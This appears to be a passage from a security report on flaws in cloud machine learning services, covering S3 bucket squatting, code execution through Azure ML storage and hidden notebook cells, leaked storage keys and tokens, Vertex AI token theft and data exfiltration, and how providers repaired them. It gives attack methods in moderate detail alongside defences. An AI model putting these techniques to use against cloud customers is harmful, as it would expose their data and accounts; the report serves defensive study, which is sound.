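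For squatting, this is reasonable advice, because nobody can take the name of a bucket that still exists. But if the customer deletes the bucket, anyone can claim its name, and any forgotten script that still uses the name will send its files to the new owner. A customer who moves to the new system and then deletes the old bucket could therefore create the problem the move was meant to prevent. AWS says it is safest to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty.

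The new system is also optional. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, S3 still creates buckets in the shared global set of names unless the request specifies the reserved set. AWS calls the reserved names a security best practice, and administrators can require their staff to use them.

A ban on creating global buckets does not stop a victim's software from writing to a squatted bucket, because the software finds that the bucket already exists and does not send a request to create it. To stop that write, an administrator also needs a condition on the bucket's owner.

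heise online's *AWS S3*, a report by the German technology publisher, says the change ends bucket squatting for new buckets. That is true of buckets that customers create under the reserved names. It is not yet true of software that builds a global name from an account ID and then looks for the bucket, and such software will remain exposed until its developers change the name it looks for or make it check the owner.

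## Running code in Azure Machine Learning by editing its storage

Researchers ran code in Azure Machine Learning by changing files in the victim's own storage, whereas bucket squatting relies on the victim's files ending up in storage that the attacker owns. The researchers needed permission to write to the victim's storage, but no role in the machine learning service.

The storage account linked to an Azure Machine Learning workspace has blob containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets, as well as the file share with users' notebooks. The containers hold job files, including the scripts that pipelines run and the logs they produce. If Azure creates the account, it names it with the workspace's name plus a nine-digit number, according to NetSPI. An administrator looking through a long list of storage accounts could easily mistake this one for ordinary data storage.

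A role that lets someone overwrite a data file in a storage account also lets them overwrite a script there. Suppose a delivery company hires a contractor to clear out old files and gives the contractor write access to all its storage accounts. The lead engineer has a pipeline that forecasts parcel volumes every night. The contractor has no role in Azure Machine Learning, so cannot open the pipeline there, but can change the files it uses.

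### A changed script in a scheduled pipeline

In 2025, Orca Security, a cloud security company, showed how editing files in the storage account used by Azure Machine Learning could give an attacker control of a job. A pipeline consists of steps, and each step uses a component, a reusable piece of a program with its own inputs and outputs. For each component, Azure Machine Learning generated an invoker script, a Python file that read the step's settings and started its code. The service stored this script in that account and read it from there when the job ran.

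Orca's researcher created a workspace, submitted one of Microsoft's ready-made text classification pipelines and scheduled it to run again on a compute instance. The researcher then created a second user who could only read and write files in the storage account. This user replaced the script of a component that prepares text and edited the component's configuration file so that the step would run the new code, which it did at the next scheduled run.

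The attacker could easily have found the right file, because each component's folder had the same name in every workspace the researcher checked. Azure Machine Learning wrote the job's output to a log in the same storage account, so the attacker could have downloaded it from there even if the training machine's internet access was blocked.

Orca reports, from its own data, that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning. The figure doesn't measure how many of them run scheduled pipelines or let outsiders write to their workspace's storage.

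### What the changed script could reach

The script's access depended on how the customer had set up the compute instance. Orca demonstrated three results, in increasing order of seriousness.

The script first read a secret from the workspace's key vault and printed it in the log. Orca notes that Microsoft does not expect customers to add their own secrets to this vault. However, Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* recommends storing secrets in a vault rather than in Python code, so some customers have probably used the workspace's vault. The vault may also hold the workspace's saved storage credentials. Orca's script retrieved the secret by name, so an attacker would have to know or guess the names unless the code could also list them.

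The researcher also used the changed script to read a secret from a key vault unrelated to the workspace. The researcher first created a user-assigned managed identity, made it an administrator of the vault, and attached it to the compute instance. The script then obtained the identity's token and read the secret. This took some extra work because the software environment for these pipelines did not pass on the identity's credentials in the usual way, but nothing blocked the request.

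The third result gave the attacker control of the whole subscription, the Azure unit that contains a customer's resources. It relied on single sign-on, which is on by default and lets code on a compute instance obtain tokens for the person the instance belongs to, so data scientists don't have to log in again whenever their code needs another Azure service. If the instance also has a managed identity, a token request returns the person's token unless it specifies that identity.

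In Orca's test, the instance belonged to the researcher's main account, which had the Owner role on the subscription and could therefore give roles to other accounts. The script used that account's token to make the storage-only user an Owner too. At the delivery company, the contractor could have gained the same control if the lead engineer was an Owner and the nightly forecast ran on the engineer's compute instance.

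The token usually belongs to the person who created the instance, but if an administrator creates an instance for a colleague, the token would be the colleague's. Orca describes the token as belonging to the creator.

Orca cites Microsoft's documentation to suggest that an instance with a system-assigned identity also gains Contributor rights over the resource group, but this is doubtful. Microsoft gives those rights to the workspace's own identity, and says users cannot obtain that identity's token. A compute instance's system-assigned identity is a separate account, and Microsoft tells customers to grant it access to storage themselves. Orca does not report using Contributor rights through the instance's identity, and the takeover of the subscription did not depend on them.

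A customer might still grant such an identity wide rights so that compute instances shut down when idle, which many companies set them to do to save money. Microsoft warns that an instance with a managed identity will not shut down when idle unless the identity has Contributor access to the workspace. Granting that access could also give any code on the instance the right to change the workspace.

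### Notebooks in the file share

NetSPI found that notebooks had the same weakness. A notebook is stored as text, so anyone who can write to the file share can add a block of code to it. The researchers added one and used a standard notebook setting to hide its code and output. When they ran the whole notebook, the new block ran too, and a green tick beside it was one of the few visible signs.

The modified code runs only when someone runs the notebook or a pipeline or schedule runs it automatically. An attacker relying on a person might wait weeks or try to persuade the notebook's owner to open it, and an abandoned notebook may never run again. If the notebook is part of a regular job, the victim doesn't need to do anything.

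With single sign-on enabled, the added code could act as either the person running the notebook or the instance's managed identity, so NetSPI advises testers to try both. A person who had not yet logged in on the instance might see an unexpected login request, which could reveal the attack.

Collecting results was less convenient with NetSPI's method than with Orca's. The attacker had to check the notebook for output or have the code send it to another machine, which a company's limits on outbound traffic might prevent.

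NetSPI also found that a user with the Reader role in the workspace could obtain the storage account's key, which gave write access to the notebooks. Microsoft has fixed that flaw, but it did not remove the underlying problem that a user who can write to the stored files can use them to run code. Researchers had previously found similar problems in other Azure services, including Function Apps, Logic Apps and Cloud Shell.

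### Whether storage access equals compute access

Microsoft told Orca Security that the pipeline behaviour was intended, because Microsoft treats access to the workspace's storage account as equal to access to the compute instance. Orca replied that even if the workspace and its storage form a single security boundary, its code had reached resources outside that boundary.

Microsoft accurately describes what storage access allows, since anyone who can change the programs a machine runs can control what it does. According to NetSPI, Microsoft also acknowledges that people who share a workspace can change one another's code. In this respect, someone with write access to the storage can do much the same as a colleague in the workspace.

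The secret in the workspace's own vault fits this model. A user who can run jobs can write one that retrieves a secret from the vault, so the changed script retrieved a secret that ordinary workspace users could also retrieve.

The unrelated key vault is weaker evidence for Orca than it first appears, because the researcher gave the managed identity access to that vault and then attached the identity to the compute instance. A customer who does this chooses to let code on the instance open the vault. Microsoft now warns customers not to give storage permissions to people who should not have access to the workspace's "computes or identities", which covers this case.

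Orca's argument is much stronger when the script runs with a person's permissions. An engineer has the Owner role to manage the subscription, and has not chosen to share it with everyone who can write to a storage account. The engineer may only have created a compute instance with the default settings. Microsoft says that other users of the workspace cannot share a compute instance as a development environment, so the engineer could reasonably expect it to be private.

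When an administrator creates a compute instance for a data scientist and includes a setup script or a custom application, Azure turns single sign-on off. For security reasons, only the data scientist can turn it on. Without this rule, the administrator's script could presumably act as the data scientist. The same reasoning applies to a script that a stranger has changed in storage, but in that case single sign-on is on by default.

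Microsoft is right that storage access amounts to control of the code, but that does not justify giving the code a person's full access. Microsoft could limit the code's access without changing how the code is stored.

The severity also varies greatly between customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* says the flaw could lead to full compromise of a subscription "under default configurations". Single sign-on was a default, but the takeover also required a pipeline running on a compute instance that belonged to an Owner. If the instance belonged to an analyst with access to one workspace, the attacker would gain only the analyst's access. Orca doesn't report how many instances belong to Owners. Pipelines seem most likely to run on an Owner's instance in small teams, where the person who sets up the subscription may also do the machine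 learning.

Customers also had less warning of this risk before Microsoft clarified its security documentation in response to Orca's report. NetSPI had found that the risk from storage access was less well documented than the ability of workspace users to edit each other's code. An administrator who gave a contractor a storage role before the clarification could easily have missed that it might let the contractor run code in the workspace.

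### Running jobs from a snapshot

Microsoft did not consider the behaviour a flaw, but it changed how jobs obtain their code. According to Orca Security, Azure Machine Learning now schedules each job with a snapshot, a copy of the component's code taken beforehand, instead of reading the script from its old location each time the job runs. Later changes to the script do not affect existing jobs and take effect only if someone updates the component or registers it again.

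This stops the attack Orca demonstrated. If the delivery company's engineer scheduled the forecast on Monday and the contractor changed the script on Tuesday, the forecast would still run Monday's code.

| What the attacker changes | Effect after the snapshot change |
|---|---|
| The script of a job that is already scheduled | The job runs the earlier copy |
| A component's script before someone updates or re-registers the component | The changed code may enter the new version |
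| A notebook that a person later opens and runs | The added code runs, as before |
| A notebook that runs on a schedule | Depends on whether the job uses its own copy of the notebook |

Orca says in one place that the change "essentially fixes the vulnerability" and in another that it helps reduce the risk. The second assessment is more accurate. Orca still advises customers to restrict write access because modified files could affect future jobs and components. If an attacker changed a script before Azure took a snapshot, the snapshot would also preserve the malicious code, and restoring the original file in storage might not remove it from later runs.

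The protection also depends on who can change the snapshots, which Orca does not discuss. Microsoft's Python library for the service has used storage containers for code snapshots since at least May 2023. Version 1.7.0 began creating a separate container for each snapshot so that administrators could set narrower permissions, according to the copy of its release history in Debian's *CHANGELOG.md*. This change was earlier than the repair Orca describes and separate from it. If the snapshots for scheduled jobs are in the same storage account, a role covering the entire account might still include them, unless Azure protects them another way.

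Microsoft's warning about storage access was still in place as of January 2026, so customers should keep treating write access to this storage account as permission to run code.

### Restricting access to the workspace's storage

The most direct defence is to give fewer people write access to the account. The delivery company could grant the contractor a role only on the accounts that contain old files, and not on the one linked to the workspace. This should cause little disruption, because few people outside the machine learning team need to change the files in the workspace's account.

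Anyone who has the storage account key can use it, whatever their role. Some companies disable these keys and rely on identities alone. But as of February 2026, Microsoft said customers had to leave key access enabled to create a compute instance. A company that uses compute instances therefore has to control who can read the key as well as who has a storage role.

Orca recommends making important scripts immutable, so that nobody can overwrite them, and keeping earlier versions of files. Immutability suits pipeline components that rarely change but is impractical for notebooks, which data scientists edit throughout the day. Earlier versions of a notebook would still help them find and undo an unexpected change.

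Orca also suggests checking a script against a checksum before running it. The company would have to keep the checksum and the program that checks it outside the storage account. Otherwise, an attacker who changed the script could change the checksum to match.

NetSPI recommends checking Azure's activity log for anyone listing the storage account's keys, which an attacker will probably do before editing a notebook. This check would miss an attacker who already had the key or whose role allowed direct access to the files. Customers can also log file changes and look for unusual edits to notebooks. Data scientists save their notebooks constantly, so knowing who made an edit is probably more useful than counting edits. An edit by a contractor's account would stand out, but the log would not show who made an edit with the account key.

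### Single sign-on by default

Restricting storage access makes it harder to insert code, and turning off single sign-on limits what inserted code can do. Microsoft promised Orca Security that it would disable single sign-on by default in a future version of the service's application programming interface (API), which programs use to create and manage compute instances.

The change had apparently not reached customers by early 2026. In December 2025, Microsoft's *ComputeInstance Class*, a reference page for the Python library, still listed "True" as the default for single sign-on. Debian's December 2025 copy of the library's release history lists no change to that default. In February 2026, Microsoft described single sign-on as disabled at creation only for instances that an administrator sets up for someone else with a script or custom application.

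Microsoft may have changed the default since then. A customer can check by creating a test instance and looking at its single sign-on setting. It makes sense to test each tool the customer uses to create instances, because a new default in the API might not affect a library that sends its own value. A new default would probably leave existing instances unchanged.

Customers can turn off single sign-on for an existing compute instance themselves, according to Microsoft's *az ml compute*. Microsoft added the command that turns it on or off in August 2024, before Orca published its research, and the command was still in preview in March 2026. Customers need to check the setting regularly, because a person to whom an administrator has assigned an instance can turn single sign-on back on, even without permission to create compute instances.

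Disabling single sign-on prevents an attacker from getting the user's token through this feature, but NetSPI points out that the attacker can still get the managed identity's token. Orca therefore advises customers to use a system-assigned identity with as few permissions as possible. Customers need to take both steps, because the instance in Orca's Owner test already had a system-assigned identity and the script still obtained the researcher's token.

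Without single sign-on, data scientists may have to log in on the instance when their code needs their personal access. Such a login could leave credentials on the machine that other code could use, so an engineer with the Owner role would be safer using a separate account with fewer permissions for machine learning work. The company could also move scheduled pipelines from personal compute instances to a compute cluster that has its own identity with limited permissions. A changed script would then get the cluster's access, unless someone had configured the job to run as the person who submitted it.

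## Leaked storage keys, access tokens and model responses

A storage account key or SAS token works for anyone who has a copy, whereas an Azure role belongs to a named account, so an administrator can look up who has the role. The harm from a leaked key or token depends on what it opens, how long it works and whether its owner can revoke it.

### Reach, lifetime and revocation

Each Azure storage account has two keys, and either one gives full control of the account until somebody replaces it. If the account belongs to an Azure Machine Learning workspace, someone who steals a key can also run code by editing the workspace's notebooks and scripts.

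A SAS token can give much narrower access, because its creator chooses which files it covers, which operations it allows and when it expires. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds. An account SAS can give access to several storage services at once, such as blob containers and file shares, while a service SAS covers resources in only one. The creator normally signs either kind with the account key. A user delegation SAS relies on the creator's login to Microsoft Entra ID, Azure's identity system. Its holder can do only what the token and the creator's own permissions both allow, and the token lasts seven days at most, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*.

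An account SAS is particularly hard to track. The creator's browser downloads the account key and signs the token locally, so Azure has no list of the tokens created, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. To cancel one token, the owner has to rotate the account key, which cancels every other token signed with it. A service SAS can refer to a stored access policy, which the owner can later change or delete, but Azure does not support these policies for an account SAS.

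An access token usually expires much sooner, but it can reach far beyond storage, to databases, virtual machines or the whole subscription.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it works | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage account key | The whole storage account | Until someone rotates it | Rotate the key |
| Account SAS | Anything up to the whole storage account | Until the expiry date its creator chose | Rotate the key that signed it |
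| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Resources in one storage service | Until it expires | Change or delete the policy |
| User delegation SAS | Blob storage that its creator can also open | Seven days at most | Remove the creator's permissions or wait |
| Access token | Whatever the identity's permissions and the token's scopes allow | Often an hour or two | Remove the identity's permissions or wait |

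A short lifetime helps most when a leak goes unnoticed. An access token found in a six-month-old log file will have expired, but a storage key in the same file may still work. A short lifetime helps less if a thief uses the token immediately, since a thief with the token of a subscription's Owner could give another account permanent access within minutes.

### Storage keys in log files

Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro found the workspace's storage key in clear text in four files on an Azure compute instance. Every instance needed the key at startup to mount the workspace's file share, which makes the shared notebooks appear as an ordinary folder. Azure Machine Learning could connect to file shares only with the storage account's name and key.

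The command that mounted the share included the key as a password. The startup task's error log recorded the whole command, and so did the system's authorisation log, which lists commands that users run with administrator rights.

Microsoft then masked the key in the error log. While studying how the repairs worked, Surana found the key again in the settings of two background programs that Microsoft installs on compute instances. One keeps the file share mounted and the other shuts down idle machines. (Microsoft calls these programs agents, but they have nothing to do with AI agents.)

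Reading the authorisation log required administrator rights, but the instance's default user could obtain them. A malicious library running as that user could presumably have done the same. Trend Micro points out that criminals already search files on cloud machines for credentials, and that malicious packages aimed at users of machine learning libraries have done so.

People also share logs. Trend Micro found a public GitHub discussion about Azure Batch AI, an older Microsoft service, that included a request for the logs from the same startup folder. Before the fix, an engineer who posted the error log from a compute instance that wouldn't start on a public forum would have exposed the storage key. A workspace's storage account accepts connections from the internet by default, so any reader could have used the key to open the company's datasets and models.

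The instance's web server similarly exposed access tokens in its log. When a user closed a terminal in the browser, the browser sent a request with the instance owner's token in the web address, which the server logged. These tokens lasted 90 minutes on average and worked from outside Azure. Since colleagues in a workspace can edit one another's notebooks, one of them could have read the log and acted as the instance's owner.

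Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, told Microsoft about the stored credentials on 23 August 2022, according to its *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023). Microsoft released a fix on 14 February 2023. Microsoft's *CVE-2023-23382 Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) gives a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. Surana later confirmed that the instance no longer stored the key in any file and that the owner's token could no longer be used to retrieve it.

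To get the fix, customers had to update the compute instance's software to version 3.0.02076.0001. The update would not have removed keys from logs that people had already copied or posted, so the energy company would also have needed to rotate its key.

Files can outlast the job that wrote them. *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, Surana's 2023 presentation at the Black Hat security conference, describes breaking out of a training job's container and leaving a file on the machine underneath. After Surana deleted the job, a new job in the same workspace sometimes ran on the same machine, and the file was still there. Surana found no sign that different customers shared these machines, so the risk seems limited to people who use the same workspace.

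### Reading a neighbour's logs

The program that mounted the file share had a second flaw, CVE-2023-28312, which Trend Micro named "MLSee". It accepted network requests without a login, so another machine in the same subnet (a section of a private network) could list the services running on the compute instance and read their logs.

The log for Jupyter, the notebook software, was the most useful to an attacker. It recorded commands that users ran with administrator rights in the browser terminal. If the energy company's engineer had typed a database password in one of these commands, an attacker who controlled a neighbouring virtual machine could have read it.

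Microsoft recommends putting compute instances in a virtual network so that customers do not have to expose them to the internet. Customers who followed this advice could still be vulnerable to MLSee, because an attacker might already have taken over a poorly maintained server on the same private network.

According to Zero Day Initiative (2023), Microsoft received the report on 16 December 2022 and released a fix in version 3.0.02199.0001 on 11 April 2023. Customers again had to take action. The program now accepts requests only through the instance's own web proxy. A separate Zero Day Initiative advisory, under the same CVE number, covers a local form of the flaw, for which an attacker must already be able to run low-privileged code on the instance.

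Microsoft's *CVE-2023-28312 Azure Machine Learning Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) again gives a score of 6.5 and lists no known exploitation. However, Trend Micro says Azure's logs would not have recorded an attack, so customers had little chance of detecting one.

### Fetching the new key after rotation

Surana and Fiser showed in *You Can't See Me* that rotating a leaked storage key, the normal response, might not have cut off an attacker's access on Azure Machine Learning.

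The program that mounted the file share obtained the storage key from a Microsoft server. It identified itself with a certificate and a private key, both stored on the compute instance. The server accepted them from any computer on the internet, so an attacker who had broken into the instance once could copy them and request the storage key from elsewhere. The server encrypted its reply, but everything needed to decrypt it was also on the instance.

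If the energy company had discovered the break-in and rotated its storage key, the attacker could have requested the new one. The certificate was valid for two years from the instance's creation. Surana and Fiser found no documented way to replace it, so the company would have had to delete the instance.

The attacker could also use the certificate to request access tokens for the instance's managed identity. Each token would expire as usual, but the attacker could keep requesting new ones. These requests were very hard to identify in Azure's sign-in log because they looked nearly the same as the instance's own, and the log recorded no network address for managed identities.

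The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 7 April 2023. Microsoft considered it low severity and said in July that a fix would take 30 to 45 days, but the researchers reported it as patched only as of January 2024. The certificate no longer works outside the compute instance. An attacker had to break into an instance first, which supports a lower rating, but the flaw would have done the most damage to customers who believed they had already dealt with a break-in.

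### Stored credentials open to the Reader role

Azure Machine Learning lets a team save its connections to storage and databases as datastores, often with the credentials. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a talk at the Disobey security conference, Philipov and Mehta (2024) reported that a user with the read-only Reader role could retrieve these credentials without breaking into a machine. The credentials included storage account keys and the secrets of service principals, which are accounts that programs use to log in.

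When NetSPI looked into the finding by Christian Philipov and Aled Mehta of the security company WithSecure, Microsoft already seemed to have stopped Readers from retrieving datastore credentials. NetSPI then found the same flaw in a separate address for the workspace's default storage, which gave Readers the key to the notebooks' storage account. Microsoft promptly fixed that flaw too.

Anyone with write permission on the workspace can still retrieve the credentials from both places. The credentials may include storage keys, SAS tokens, service principal secrets and passwords for SQL, PostgreSQL and MySQL databases, depending on what the team has saved.

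This is partly because notebooks need the datastore credentials to open the data. NetSPI notes that an attacker with this much access might find it easier to query the data from a notebook. But a copied credential also works outside the workspace. If the energy company ends a contractor's access on Friday, a database password that the contractor copied on Thursday will keep working until somebody changes it.

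Administrators can watch Azure's activity log for requests to list a workspace's secrets. They can also use identity-based access where the storage supports it.

### The 38-terabyte leak

In June 2023, Wiz found that Microsoft AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data through an account SAS token. The researchers had published image recognition models in a GitHub repository with a link for downloading them from Azure storage. The token in the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models.

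The account contained backups of two employees' workstations, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the data included the backups and Teams messages, and said the two workstation users had since left the company. It said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company discusses what the passwords gave access to or whether they still worked, which would partly determine whether other services were at risk.

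The token gave full control, so anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete files. The models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Users would have had good reason to trust the files, since the download instructions came from Microsoft's GitHub account. Wiz does not report that anybody tampered with the models.

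The researchers first put the token on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended the date to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the leak on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. The exposure lasted almost three years, but would have ended in less than 15 months without the extension.

Microsoft regularly scans its public repositories for secrets, and the scan had detected this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It also expanded the checks it provides for GitHub's secret scanning, which now flag SAS tokens with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

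This was misuse of a storage feature, not a flaw in Azure Machine Learning. Azure Storage allowed what the token permitted. Surana and Fiser think the storage account probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace, because its name and several container names match those the service creates. Even if it did, the researchers could have made the same mistake with any Azure storage account.

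Microsoft also says there was no vulnerability in the SAS feature itself. Wiz accepts that the researchers misconfigured the token but argues that account SAS tokens are unsafe for sharing files outside a company because they are hard to monitor and cancel. Wiz sells tools for finding such tokens, but its criticism is fair. This storage account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. Microsoft's post says that owners can cancel SAS access to a container without rotating the account key, but this requires stored access policies, which Microsoft's own documentation says do not work with an account SAS, the kind that leaked.

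Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. This works for a program that can request new links, but not for a download link that people may follow years after publication. For public files, Wiz's advice to use a separate storage account is more practical. If the researchers had done that, the same token would not have exposed the workstation backups. They would still have needed to make the link read-only to protect the models from tampering.

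### Other users' tokens in Vertex AI Workbench

Code can obtain an attached identity's token from the metadata service, as in the attacks on Vertex AI's service agents. Vertex AI Workbench can also put a user's token there, so that the notebook runs with that user's permissions. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-2244, that could let an attacker steal this token from a user in another organisation.

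Google blocked SSH logins, custom scripts and custom containers on these notebooks to keep other people away from the user's credentials. But one of Google's own startup scripts sent a report on whether the machine had started correctly, and included the token of the machine's current identity. Whoever created the notebook could choose the address that received the report.

The script normally ran only when the machine first started, before the user's token was present. But upgrading the notebook ran the script again without clearing the token. An attacker who had created the notebook and directed its reports to their own server would then receive the user's token.

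The attack worked only if the victim had allowed Workbench to use their account and opened the attacker's notebook by clicking "Open JupyterLab" in Google's console. Colleagues and research partners often share notebooks, so a request to open one might not have seemed suspicious. The attacker could then act as the victim until the token expired, which might have meant access to a few datasets if the victim was a junior analyst, or control of many projects if the victim was an administrator.

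A company could not have prevented this by securing its own notebooks, because the vulnerable machine belonged to the attacker. Google had to fix it, and did so by blocking the setting that controlled where the script sent its report and removing the script from new Workbench images.

Tenable reported the flaw on 23 November 2025 and learned on 17 February 2026 that Google had fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026) gives the affected period as 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026 and says users do not need to do anything. CISA knew of no exploitation and did not consider the attack automatable, according to GCVE (2026).

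### Responses sent to the wrong recipients

Vertex AI has also exposed data without anyone stealing a credential. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that the service was sending some language model responses to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud rates the flaw, CVE-2025-11915, as medium severity.

Some of Google's internal proxies, which pass requests and responses between customers and models, mishandled the `Expect: 100-continue` header. A program uses this header to ask whether the server will accept a request before sending its main part. Because of the fault, a response meant for one request could be sent in reply to a later request on the same connection. The fault affected streaming requests, in which the answer arrives in pieces while the model is still writing it.

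If a law firm had used a model to summarise a confidential settlement, the summary could have appeared in an unrelated company's application. The recipient had no obvious way to choose whose response arrived, so this would have been a poor way to spy on a particular firm. But while a firm can cancel a stolen key, it could not have undone this leak once someone else had read the summary.

Google's own models, including Gemini, were unaffected. Google repaired the others at different times over about three days.

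| Models | Time of repair (US Pacific time) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | 26 September, 12:45 a.m. |
| Open models that Google hosts, including DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss | 28 September, 2:43 a.m. |
| Mistral and AI21 models | 28 September, 11:00 a.m. |
| Models that customers deployed themselves and called through certain methods on public endpoints | 28 September, 7:10 p.m. |

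Customers who deployed models on dedicated or private endpoints were not affected. Dedicated endpoints were already the default for models from Model Garden, Google's model catalogue, so many customers were probably unaffected.

Google says only that the fault misrouted a "limited amount" of responses. It does not say when the problem began, so the exposure may have lasted longer than the five days between its discovery and the last repair. Google has since added tests and monitoring to detect the fault if it returns.

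### Carrying data past a network boundary

In December 2024, Google announced that it had fixed CVE-2024-12236, a medium-severity flaw that let data out through Gemini despite a VPC Service Controls boundary.

Gemini can answer questions about images and other media. A program could give Vertex AI the web address of a file, and Vertex AI would fetch the file for the model. An attacker inside the boundary could hide confidential data in a web address that pointed to a server they controlled. Vertex AI would send the data to that server when it tried to fetch the file, even if the file did not exist.

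This was another confused deputy problem. The boundary was supposed to stop the attacker's code from sending data to an outside server, but Vertex AI could contact the server on the code's behalf.

The attacker already had to be inside the boundary, with access to the data and permission to use Gemini, so the flaw did not let them read any new data. It mattered most to customers who relied on the boundary to contain a malicious employee or compromised notebook. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so copying a large dataset would have taken many requests, but a password or storage key would have fitted in one.

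Vertex AI now returns an error if a request contains a media file URL and the customer has VPC Service Controls turned on. Customers did not have to install anything, but those who use VPC Service Controls must supply media files another way.

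## How the providers classified, repaired and announced the flaws

Google gave the Gemini flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that security teams and scanning tools use to identify what needs fixing. It repaired the flaw on its own servers and told customers they had nothing to install. Google called the Ray cluster shell "working as intended", so the shell got no CVE number. A provider's classification therefore affects who hears about a problem and whether anyone repairs it.

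In the table, "Days" counts the days from the first report of a flaw to the provider's repair. For the misrouted responses, the count starts when Google discovered the flaw itself. "None reported" means the published accounts of the flaw mention none.

| Disclosure | Attacker's starting point | Provider's classification | Repair | Days | CVE or bulletin | Action asked of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
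| Storage key in Azure log files, February 2023 | Access to the compute instance | Flaw | New instance software | 175 | CVE-2023-23382 | Update |
| Azure instance logs, April 2023 | Same private network | Flaw | New instance software | 116 | CVE-2023-28312 | Update |
| SageMaker Canvas bucket, August 2024 | Outside | Flaw | Another name if the expected one is taken | 38 | None reported | None |
| ModeLeak, November 2024 | Permission to create jobs, or a poisoned model that the victim deploys | Not published | Not described | Not published | None reported | None reported |
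| Azure Reader role, 2024 or later | Read-only role in the workspace | Not published | Readers can no longer get the storage key | Not published | None reported | None reported |
| SageMaker default role, 2025 | A malicious model that the victim deploys | "Operating as expected" | Narrower role for new users | Not published | None reported | AWS emailed customers with old roles |
| Azure ML Compute, April 2025 | Some existing access | Critical flaw | Not described | Not published | CVE-2025-30390 | None |
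| Azure pipeline scripts, 2025 | Write access to the workspace's storage | Intended | Jobs run from snapshots | Not published | None reported | Restrict storage access |
| Misrouted Vertex AI responses, October 2025 | No attacker needed | Medium-severity flaw | Corrected proxies | 5 | CVE-2025-11915 | None |
| Ray shell and agent updates, January 2026 | Viewer role, or permission to update an agent | "Working as intended" | None announced | – | None reported | None reported |
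| Vertex AI Experiments bucket, February 2026 | Outside | High-severity flaw | Library version 1.133.0 | Not published | CVE-2026-2473 | None |
| Vertex AI Workbench tokens, 2026 | Outside, if the victim opens a notebook | Flaw | Blocked setting, removed script | 68 | CVE-2026-2244 | None |
| Agent Engine's default account, March 2026 | Permission to deploy an agent | Not published | Revised documentation | – | None reported | Use their own service account |
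| SageMaker library's signing keys, February to September 2026 | Permission to view settings and write files | Flaw | New library versions | Not published | Three CVEs | Upgrade |
| Vertex AI model uploads, June 2026 | Outside | Top-severity flaw | Library versions 1.144.0 and 1.148.0 | 26 and 41 | None by 30 October | Upgrade, on Unit 42's advice |

### How long the repairs took

Aqua Security reported the SageMaker bucket flaw on 16 February 2024. AWS confirmed the repair 38 days later, on 25 March, but may have finished it some days earlier. Google took a similar time to repair the flaw in model uploads. According to Hadad, Google gave the report top priority after four days and top severity after five, then released the random bucket names on day 26 and the ownership check on day 41.

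Measuring repair time to the first fix can make a provider look faster than it was. AWS confirmed a repair to CloudFormation after 29 days, but an attacker could still block the upload feature. AWS confirmed the final repair on 26 June, 131 days after the original report.

In a rough comparison of the Azure cases, repairs on the provider's servers took less time than repairs that customers install. On 31 October 2022, Microsoft used an online update to fix two cases of credentials stored in clear text. Zero Day Initiative had reported one 27 days earlier. The other, described in Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service JWT Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure* (2023), took 59 days. The two flaws that needed new software on customers' compute instances took 116 and 175 days.

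Four cases are too few to show that server-side repairs are faster, and there is a counterexample. Microsoft gave a low severity rating to the flaw that let an attacker fetch a new storage key after rotation, and the researchers did not say it was patched until about nine months after Microsoft received their report. A flaw's severity may affect repair time as much as where the repair is made.

These figures exclude the time customers took to install an update. Google finished its work on model uploads in 41 days, but a notebook with an old copy of the library is still vulnerable.

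Several disclosures have no published timeline. NetSPI says Microsoft fixed the Reader role "promptly". Unit 42 gives no dates for ModeLeak, but one of its screenshots shows a model evaluation created on 8 December 2023, so the research may have been under way about 11 months before publication.

### Whether the attacker's starting point predicts the response

One might expect providers to repair flaws that outsiders can exploit and to classify privilege escalation within a project as intended behavior, because a provider promises to isolate its customers from one another but leaves each customer to decide how far to trust its own staff.

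The cases in the table fit the expectation about outsiders well. Google and AWS repaired all four flaws that let attackers work from their own cloud accounts, and AWS had also fixed the 2021 notebook takeover. SageMaker's default role is a partial exception. An outsider's malicious model could have exploited the role, but AWS said the service was operating as expected.

Google and AWS both acted on flaws that an attacker could exploit only with existing permissions in the customer's project or account. Google fixed the flaw that allowed the ModeLeak attack on custom jobs, though it may have had reasons of its own, since the stolen credentials also gave access to its internal container images. AWS assigned CVE numbers to the signing-key flaws.

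Microsoft also fixed the flaw in the Reader role. NetSPI argues that the flaw broke the boundary between Azure's management plane, where people view and configure resources, and its data plane, where they read and write the contents. A Reader should be able to see that a storage account exists without being able to obtain the key to its files.

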